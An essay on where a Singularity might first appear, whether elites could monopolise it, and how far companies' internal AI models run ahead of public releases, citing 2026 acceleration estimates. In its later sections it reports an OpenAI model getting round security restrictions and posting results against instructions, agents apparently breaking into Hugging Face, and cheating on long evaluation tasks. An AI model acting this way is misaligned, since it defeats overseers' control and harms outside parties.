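# Whether a Singularity would appear in a laboratory or a secret military programme, and whether elites could monopolise or suppress it

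## What is a Singularity, and in what ways could it first appear?

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which superhuman machine intelligence makes technical and social change too fast for people to predict or direct. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and philosophers and AI researchers have argued ever since about whether it will happen and when. Such a machine might first run in a company's laboratory or in a secret military programme, and the people who had it might share it, keep it for themselves or try to suppress it.

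The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "Singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) traced it to a 1950s conversation in which John von Neumann described accelerating progress as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered an intellect greater than ours essential to a Singularity, and expected only a glut of technical riches without one.

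### Machines that design machines

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, traces the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and people would not need to invent anything after it. The better machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good named an "intelligence explosion".

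Good had discussed an earlier version of the idea in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), a collection of scientists' conjectures. He suggested that if you could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, you could probably build one with a baby's for many times the money. For a little more, you could build a baby Newton, which its makers could educate, teach about its own construction and ask for a larger and cheaper design. In his fuller paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His guess about the circuitry has held up, but he also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, and it didn't.

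Good's premises don't determine how quickly each redesign would follow the last. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) never exceeds two years, however many generations there are. If each redesign instead takes twice as long as the last, because the easy improvements have gone, four generations take fifteen years (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) and there is no intelligence explosion. Sceptics focus on roughly this gap. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading defences of the idea rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

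Good wrote that the machine is the last necessary invention provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people often drop when they quote him. Vinge doubted that it would be docile. He wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Anyone who worries that a small group will monopolise the technology (use it while denying it to others) is assuming that Good's condition will hold at least for a while, because the group could not use a machine that did not obey it.

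### Vinge's four routes, and his case against bans

Vinge presented his essay at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he saw four ways it might come:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users;
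- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Only the first of these routes closely resembles a project with a building, a budget and a director, and today's AI companies follow it. A network that woke up would have no obvious owner. Vinge called the third route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier than pure AI. It would produce superhuman people, and he conceded that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He also expected the decisive event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. If he was right, a laboratory could have a superhuman intelligence for some time before anyone inside or outside knew.

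Vinge thought governments could not prevent a Singularity by forbidding it, even if every one of them understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and rivals know that giving up the advance means giving up the advantage. The symposium version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), states more fully that passing laws or having customs against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". By the same reasoning, Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

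The argument is persuasive mainly because nobody has to choose the Singularity itself. People only have to keep choosing the next useful product or weapon. But the argument assumes that each party expects to gain from going ahead, which is not true of every technology. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally after concluding that hostile states and terrorists could easily copy them once it had done the hard work of creating them. A government that saw superhuman AI the same way would have a reason to stop, whatever its rivals did. Chalmers uses the term "motivational defeaters" for such reasons, which might lead people not to build something they could build.

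Shulman and Armstrong, in an outline of a paper on AI arms races, adopt Chalmers's term and explain why restraint would be harder than it was with nuclear weapons. AI brings large civilian benefits at every step. It needs no rare radioactive materials, only skilled people and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers across whole countries. (The hardware has since grown into very large data centres, which are much easier to find than a room of computers.) A state that broke a treaty and completed an intelligence explosion in secret might also become too strong for anyone to punish. But they also note that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, since a botched project could kill everyone. Vinge's flat "cannot" is therefore too strong. He has a good argument that a partial ban will fail, but a weaker one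 that a universal ban with inspectors must fail too.

His conclusion is also narrower than it first appears. Even if competition means that a ban only ensures someone else gets the machine first, his conclusion leaves open who that would be and whether they would remain the only ones to have it.

### The fear of a tiny elite

The worry about that winner is older than the present AI industry. Its best-known statement comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The passage forms paragraphs 172 to 174 in the text that The Washington Post (1995) printed under duress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and in 1998 he gave part of the forthcoming book to Bill Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The passage troubled Joy, who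 reprinted it in *Wired* magazine in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), so it is easy to credit it to Kurzweil or Joy by mistake. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but said he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage.

Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. People might then let the machines make all the decisions, probably by drifting into such dependence on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. Alternatively, people might keep control. An ordinary person might then still control a car or a personal computer, but the large systems would be in the hands of "a tiny elite". He writes that this is already the case today, but that two things would change. Better techniques would give the elite a firmer grip on everyone else, and the elite would no longer need other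 people's labour, making them superfluous. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, a humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out, and a soft-hearted one might keep them fed, occupied and medicated, with the status of domestic animals.

The argument depends on the second difference. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, clerks and workers who could refuse, and machines that replaced all of them would remove that check. Kaczynski asserts that an elite would control the machines, but he does not explain how it would come to hold them, why its members would stay united, or why competitors would not build their own. His remark about cars and personal computers is shrewder, because in it he distinguishes having some machines from having the ones that matter. People could have excellent AI on their telephones while a few hundred others controlled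 something far better.

Joy's own fear was nearly the reverse. The press seized on the Unabomber quotation, as The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) noted, but his main concern was destructive self-replication by robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines. He expected these to come within reach of individuals and small groups, who would need knowledge but no large facilities. His essay therefore contains warnings about both too few and too many people having a technology, and most proposals for controlling AI reduce one of these dangers by increasing the other. The essay also bears on where a Singularity would begin. Governments developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, but Joy observed that companies were doing almost all the development of the new technologies. The commercial uses were so plain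 that he found it hard to imagine anyone confining the work to national laboratories.

### What there is to own

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, rather than the single physical "machine" that Good and Vinge seemed to have in mind. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well on enormous quantities of text and other material. The finished numbers, called **weights**, are stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files and enough computers can run the model. A thief who copied the files would have the trained model without paying to train it.

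**Compute** is the computing capacity needed to train and run a model. The largest training runs occupy data centres full of specialised chips for weeks or months. After training, an owner with more compute can run more copies of the model at once or give each copy longer to work on a problem. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when more capable ones appear.

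**Internal deployment** is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. Staff might have it write software, run experiments or help design the next model. The release gap is the time between this first use and public release. Good's feedback loop requires only internal deployment, since a machine can design its successor without being released.

Developers can release a model to different degrees. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot take them back. More often, a company keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send in requests, so it can monitor or limit their use, or cut them off. Under restricted access, only chosen users can use the model or its most powerful functions.

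### Four questions that people run together

The phrase "secret military AI" combines assumptions about who builds the system, who knows it exists, who may use it, and how fast it improves. These need not go together. Knowledge of the system can also be partial, since outsiders may know that a laboratory has a new model without knowing how good it is. The table compares four simplified cases on each of these points, and a real project could fall between two of them.

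| Case | Who builds it | Who knows it exists | Who may use it | What the pace depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open laboratory | A company, university or group that publishes its methods and weights | Anyone who follows the field | Anyone with enough compute | Work in many places, since outsiders can improve each version |
| Closed laboratory | A company | Its staff, and others as far as the company tells them | Staff first, then customers on the company's terms, or nobody else | The company's compute and people, and the model's own work on its successor |
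| Secret state programme | A military or intelligence agency, perhaps with contractors | People with security clearance | The agency and the leaders above it | The compute and talent that a state can gather without attracting notice |
| Private laboratory under state control | A company's engineers, on the state's terms | The public may know the company but not its newest model | Whomever the state permits | The company's resources and the state's money, less the delays that security rules cause |

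People can know that a technology exists without being able to use it. After Hiroshima the world knew that the atomic bomb existed and worked, but the United States was the only country that had one until the Soviet test of 1949. An AI company could similarly announce a system and publish its test results, but keep the weights and decide who got to use them.

The value of such a monopoly depends on the fourth question. If AI improves slowly, a six-month lead is a commercial nuisance for everyone else. Shulman and Armstrong point out that in a fast intelligence explosion, a rival only months behind could be many generations of technology behind. The leader might then hold what later writers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

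Companies as well as militaries can keep a system secret. Ordinary commercial confidentiality is enough, and the motive may be as simple as staying ahead of competitors or avoiding regulators. In an online post, *Risk Spectrum for Undisclosed AGI Development and Deployment*, Blindfayth (2025) imagines six forms of undisclosed artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do). Two are chiefly state projects, a national-security asset and a covert weapon. The others are a well-meaning private project, a company that uses its system only in-house, an unknown private network, and a system that emerges unplanned. The post is useful only as a list, because it states no basis for the probabilities it gives the six forms, and the forum LessWrong rejected it as probably the work of a language model.

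A system can also move from one row of the table to another without any change to its weights. The Foundational Research Institute (2013) thought it unlikely that the armed forces of powerful countries would let private AI research continue indefinitely, and expected the US military to step in and confiscate it at some point. In that case, a company would have built the system, but a government would be the one allowed to use it.

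## Would it come as one laboratory prototype or by degrees?

Someone could hide, seize or monopolise the first superhuman AI only if it were a distinct system, different in kind from what its makers had a month earlier. Researchers have argued for nearly two decades about whether such a system will appear.

### The "foom" debate

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this question with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The institute later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" meaning a very sudden take-off. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with the right design could build a system able to rewrite its own code, and that every gain would make the system better at finding the next one. In an essay that year he compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which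 Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by adding uranium and graphite layer by layer. The reaction died away as long as each fission set off slightly less than one further fission on average. Once the figure passed one, the reaction grew by itself, although the last layer was much like those before it.

Hanson replied that innovation rarely works like this. He argued that progress comes from many small tools and pieces of knowledge scattered across the economy, and that groups that fall behind buy from the leaders or copy them. Growth might speed up sharply, as it did after farming and industry began, but it would do so across the whole economy rather than within one team. The dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, so a few insights could matter enormously, while Hanson emphasised content, which takes a long time to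 accumulate and which no small team could gather alone.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at AI research, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will use it. He also made a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At today's growth of about 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" take-off would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

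If Yudkowsky is right, there would be a recognisable prototype, at least in hindsight, and the world outside the laboratory could look ordinary the day before the prototype started to improve itself. If Hanson or Christiano is right, anyone looking for the first such system will have to pick a threshold, as historians do with the first computer. Several rivals would have something nearly as good, and the economy would already be changing. A secret prototype is much easier to imagine if Yudkowsky is right, because in a gradual transition its owner would have to hide it from people who were a few months from building their own.

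Yudkowsky and Christiano resumed the argument in 2021 and compared forecasts. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's side only slightly, since both men had thought it unlikely.

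### Why companies do the work

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and in attracting and keeping talented people. DeepMind had already sold itself to Google in 2014. Both laboratories found they could not pay for the research they wanted to do without a company's access to capital.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Chips took the largest share, but research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the models examined in detail. These researchers are scarce, and a university that matched their salaries still couldn't give them the computers they need to use their skills.

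Companies also sell their models to customers, and more revenue buys more compute, which produces a better model to sell. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold rate in the part of 2026 he could measure. Companies also raise money from investors. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* described the sale as potentially the largest in history.

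AI development has not matched what either Hanson or Yudkowsky described in 2008. A small team with a clever idea can't reach the frontier without a data centre, which supports Hanson's view. But the work hasn't spread evenly across the economy. A few companies train single general systems that use the same basic architecture for prose, programming and mathematics, which seems to support Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture.

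### Two counts of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, twice tried to list everyone working on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Seth Baum compiled the first list, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), by searching publications, websites and other open sources for active projects. He recorded each project's type of institution, nationality, size, stated goals, work on safety, openness of code and military connections. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most belonged to companies or universities, and all the larger ones were in the United States or allied countries.

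Few of the projects had military connections that Baum could identify, and those that did were mostly American academic groups with defence funding. Such funding is a weak connection, since a professor with a navy grant may publish everything. However, Singapore's national defence laboratory had its own project on the list.

McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the exercise in the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Compared with the 2017 projects, these were smaller, more often in private companies and less likely to publish their code.

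The surveys show that the move into companies was under way before chatbots made it obvious. They are poor evidence about secret programmes, because a search of public sources cannot find a project that publishes nothing and may miss military connections that were kept quiet. Nobody could have used a list that put a professor's cognitive model beside DeepMind to predict which projects would lead the field. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, after both surveys, and within five years it was one of the leaders.

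### Bends in the curve, but few jumps

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. The best score has climbed in small steps, but Epoch AI, the research institute that computes the index, found that it grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. Around then, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

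The steps also came from different companies. In Epoch AI's table of the best models without this kind of reasoning, the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Google, back to Anthropic and back to Google between May and December 2024. The top score rose from 128.8 to 135.2 in steps of less than three points, smaller than the margin of error on most of the scores. Two years later the leaders were still close. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. He also reported scores on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of 65 for Fable, 62 for Astra and 61 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. This is close to what Christiano's view predicts, at least for models on sale, though companies also have unreleased ones.

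METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It found steady exponential growth in time horizons, and in January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 to keep up. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and thought the companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. METR still regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Reviewers also judged that at least 16% of models' apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours involved cheating or were otherwise illegitimate.

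METR's time-horizon curve, one of the best known in the field, stops being reliable where a sudden change would be most interesting. If a model's horizon jumped from 20 hours to 200 tomorrow, METR could not tell the two apart using its present tasks.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI doing AI research, so evidence about how much of that research AI does is more relevant than test scores. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, its estimate of the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index does not measure how much Claude speeds up research and development overall.

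Anthropic was cautious about how much AI had sped up its work overall. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company acknowledged in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which saw both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and, KSL reported, said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

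METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to results from unreleased models and about fifteen interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, they judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported their very uncertain guess that AI accounted for around 80% of the current speed-up.

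The August finding of no twofold acceleration is therefore out of date, but the newer estimate is less certain than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae notes METR's worry that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. A "doubling" also assumes that every point on an invented scale represents the same amount of progress.

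Staff opinion is weaker evidence still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that users of Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR gave these informal polls little weight. In its review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used. Even if programmers write twelve times as much code, their experiments may take just as long to finish.

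Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that a full account would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had some reason to welcome news that it was speeding up, but METR took no payment for the work, and Anthropic had published the lower figure itself. The best available estimate is roughly twice the old pace, but it covers only Anthropic, and METR's staff heard that people with AI assistants still do most of the research.

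There is no equivalent report for OpenAI. It announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028. Zvi reported that in late November OpenAI released figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed that other companies use the same measure of pace. Perplexity is, roughly, how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It does not have the kind of ceiling that METR's tasks have, but it is a very indirect measure of what a model can do.

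### When a feedback loop sustains itself

A twofold speed-up could be a single boost, like the gain from a better programming language, or the start of a feedback loop. Economists have begun to model the difference. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced one such paper in a July 2026 note for METR, on whether the feedback could become strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

In the usual growth model, the answer depends on how much extra research effort helps (λ) and how quickly new ideas become harder to find (β). If A is the quality of AI software and R is the amount of research effort, the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β. While people do the research, R grows slowly. If AI does all of it, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

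Good's argument left two kinds of series open, and the larger exponent determines which one occurs. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the doublings come faster and faster. In the idealised model, any number of them take less than eight times as long in total as the first. If λ is smaller than β by 0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last and there is no explosion, even with machines doing all the work.

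The supply of chips complicates this, because research requires experiments as well as thought. If a laboratory's compute is fixed, a million extra artificial researchers may mostly wait for the same machines. METR saw no bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms likely to stop further progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times as more information came in, and it was not confident of the result. In any case, the public cannot estimate λ − β from a single speed-up figure. That would take several years of data or access to what Anthropic removed.

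### Smooth scores and sudden power

Scores could go on rising smoothly right through a change that nobody would call smooth. One reason is that long tasks punish small errors. Suppose a job has 500 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of single steps right will finish the job less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% it will finish about 61% of the time, and at 99.99% about 95%. On a test of single steps, these models look almost identical. In practice, the worst of them needs a person beside it and the best can work alone. (Real systems can notice and repair mistakes, so the change may be less sharp, but the direction is the same.)

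Automation has a similar threshold. If people still do a tenth of the research and cannot work any faster, the whole can speed up at most tenfold, however fast the machines are. If people do a hundredth, the limit is a hundredfold, and if they do none, there is no such limit. An index like Anthropic's could therefore climb steadily to 100% while most of the speed-up came in the last few percentage points. Fermi's reactor behaved in much this way, so Yudkowsky's analogy still holds even though he was wrong about the small team.

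Mathematics may already be an example. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano argued that AI had driven more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had seen, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute. Zvi's newsletter reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have since proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, but even without that proof, the public indices gave little sign that mathematics would advance so quickly that autumn.

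Christiano's view has changed. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, notes that he spoke as a private citizen in their November 16 interview. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a smooth-looking transition and admitting that AI has advanced far faster than he expected. He gave METR's findings as one of his reasons, so his view and those findings are not independent evidence.

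He has not adopted the lone-inventor theory. The weaker predecessors he predicted have appeared, and people use them. His economic criterion looks less likely to be met. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, and if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027, the four-year doubling would have very little time to happen before the faster one.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. Erdil, despite his later date, still put it at around 20%.

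Shulman and Armstrong's point about short leads also holds if gradual progress later speeds up. Christiano thinks ten years of progress could happen in one. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate, roughly the gap between GPT-4o in May 2024 and the models of November 2026.

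## How far can a company's best system be ahead of what the public knows?

A lead gives a company the most freedom while it is secret, because rivals don't hurry to catch up and governments see no reason to step in. But companies don't always want that much secrecy, and in 2026 they often told the public what an unreleased model had done.

### From training to release

A developer saves copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. Staff can test any of these copies, so they start learning what the model can do long before training ends. The company's evaluators measure its abilities and look for dangerous behaviour. If they are satisfied, a few employees start using it for real work, and later many do. The release gap runs from this first use to the public release. Before the release, the company may show the model to officials, publish some of its results or give chosen customers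 early access. Finally it adds safeguards, sets aside enough chips to serve everyone and releases the model.

In practice the stages overlap. OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 open problems in mathematics in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Release does not always close the gap either. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version as well as the finished model. Customers who see the released model refuse a task therefore don't learn what the staff's version would do.

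Gaps of about half a year have occurred before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that when one of the company's experimental models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, OpenAI had no plans to release it for months. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a remark from that week, apparently by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, that people at a frontier laboratory usually know where the frontier is "months before anyone else". But a company's own staff can also be unaware of what its best system can do. The Olympiad result surprised many of OpenAI's researchers because a small team had achieved it with new techniques.

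### Reasons to hold a model back

Safety is the reason companies give most readily for holding back a model. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra needed extra layers of protection during development as well as at release, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has given only selected users access to its most powerful Mythos models.

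A company may also see little point in selling an expensive model if a cheaper one is nearly as good, particularly when the chips needed to serve customers could be used to train the expensive model's replacement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the smaller model, Sol, scores within half a point of Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost, and that many OpenAI employees use Sol by default.

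Competition gives companies two more reasons to withhold a model. Rivals can study a released model's answers, train their own models on them, and see what they have to match. And a model that speeds up research may be worth more to its owner for internal research than as a product. Keeping a model in-house also postpones legal duties, since most of them begin under current rules when a company releases a system to outsiders, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

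The need for revenue pushes companies to release their best systems. A company that sells nothing new loses customers to one that does, and loses the revenue that pays for its next data centre. This pressure has probably done more than any law to keep the delay between building a system and releasing it short. It would weaken if investors were willing to fund a laboratory's internal progress without seeing products, or if the internal work became valuable enough to outweigh a few quarters of lost revenue.

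*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes a company whose best system is well ahead of what the public knows. Early in 2027 the company, OpenBrain, withholds a model called Agent-2, citing its dangers, but mainly because it wants the model for research. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know everything Agent-2 can do. The public still uses the previous generation of products. OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March, and in July it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version. When Agent-4 arrives in September, the public has only Agent-3-mini. Most people first hear of Agent-4's alarming behaviour in October, when somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*.

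The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen. But it shows that the company only has to keep its newest model secret, and that its existence, its buildings and even most of its products can be public.

### What six months could hide

The company's hidden lead over such a gap depends on how fast it is improving. If the normal rate of progress is r per year and the company is improving m times as fast, a gap of t years means a hidden lead of r × m × t.

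The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If progress does not speed up, a six-month lead over what the public knows would amount to 7.5 points. That is slightly more than the top score for models without extended reasoning rose between May and December 2024. People outside the company would notice the difference but recognise the technology.

Suppose a company's internal research progressed four times faster. In the same six months, it would make 15 × 4 × 0.5 = 30 points of hidden progress, equal to two years at the ordinary rate. Nobody has shown that any company has reached this speed. *AI 2027* gives a multiplier of four for Agent-3, but only for progress in algorithms.

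Both calculations assume that the newest public model is what the company had six months earlier, that progress is steady and that a point means the same amount anywhere on the scale. The hypothetical case also assumes that research runs at the full fourfold speed from the first day and that index points rise in proportion to research speed. If the speed-up instead grew evenly from one to four over the six months, it would average 2.5, and the company's hidden lead would be 18.75 points. Doubling the present rate would give a hidden lead of 15 points. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower all these figures.

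The larger gap would also be hard to hide while selling the model, since everyone would see a 30-point jump when the company released it after six months. To hide its pace, the company would have to withhold the model or sell a weaker one.

### What outsiders knew in 2026

The best-documented cases of unreleased models are OpenAI's, largely because OpenAI publicised them. This sample is biased because it leaves out any model that a company never mentioned.

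In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, first told the public how the model had behaved when staff used it. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and its persistence led it to get round security restrictions that would have stopped earlier models. OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, built a monitor that follows a whole task rather than single actions, and then restored limited access. The model had been back in use for several weeks before the public learned of the pause.

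A few outsiders had come across the model's work sooner. OpenAI had tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The contest's instructions were to submit results publicly, and the model got past its restrictions and did so. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had seen the new training method. Six successive record submissions cited it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one of them.

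The July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face also came to light from outside the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Astra's existence also became public through its results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of the unreleased model's proofs at the start of August. AI Central's newsletter *Setting The Stage* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had demonstrated Astra the week before to an audience that included the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and several senators. If that is right, senior officials knew about the model about five weeks before customers began to get it in September.

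By then OpenAI already had a better system internally. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, gives a proof from that system that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* reports OpenAI's account that it had been training the new model since August 28, and Báo Gia Lai's *OpenAI công bố lời giải AI cho bài toán Navier–Stokes* adds the dates and scale of the run.

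| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What OpenAI had told the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 28 | Training of the new model is under way | Nothing about its mathematical results |
| September 2–5 | About 10,000 agents at once work on Navier–Stokes and find a proof in some 88 hours | Still nothing about the proof |
| September 8 | The model is significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra | The proof, and the fact that a stronger internal model exists |
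| Later in September | The model has solved more than 100 open problems | The number of problems, but not which ones |
| October 6 | OpenAI has tried the model on about 4,000 problems | 722 manuscripts in 372 families, without the model's name or the prompts |

Within two weeks, the public learned that the model existed, but it waited about a month more for most of the results. OpenAI said it was working on a release but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It is unclear how the model relates to GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in November.

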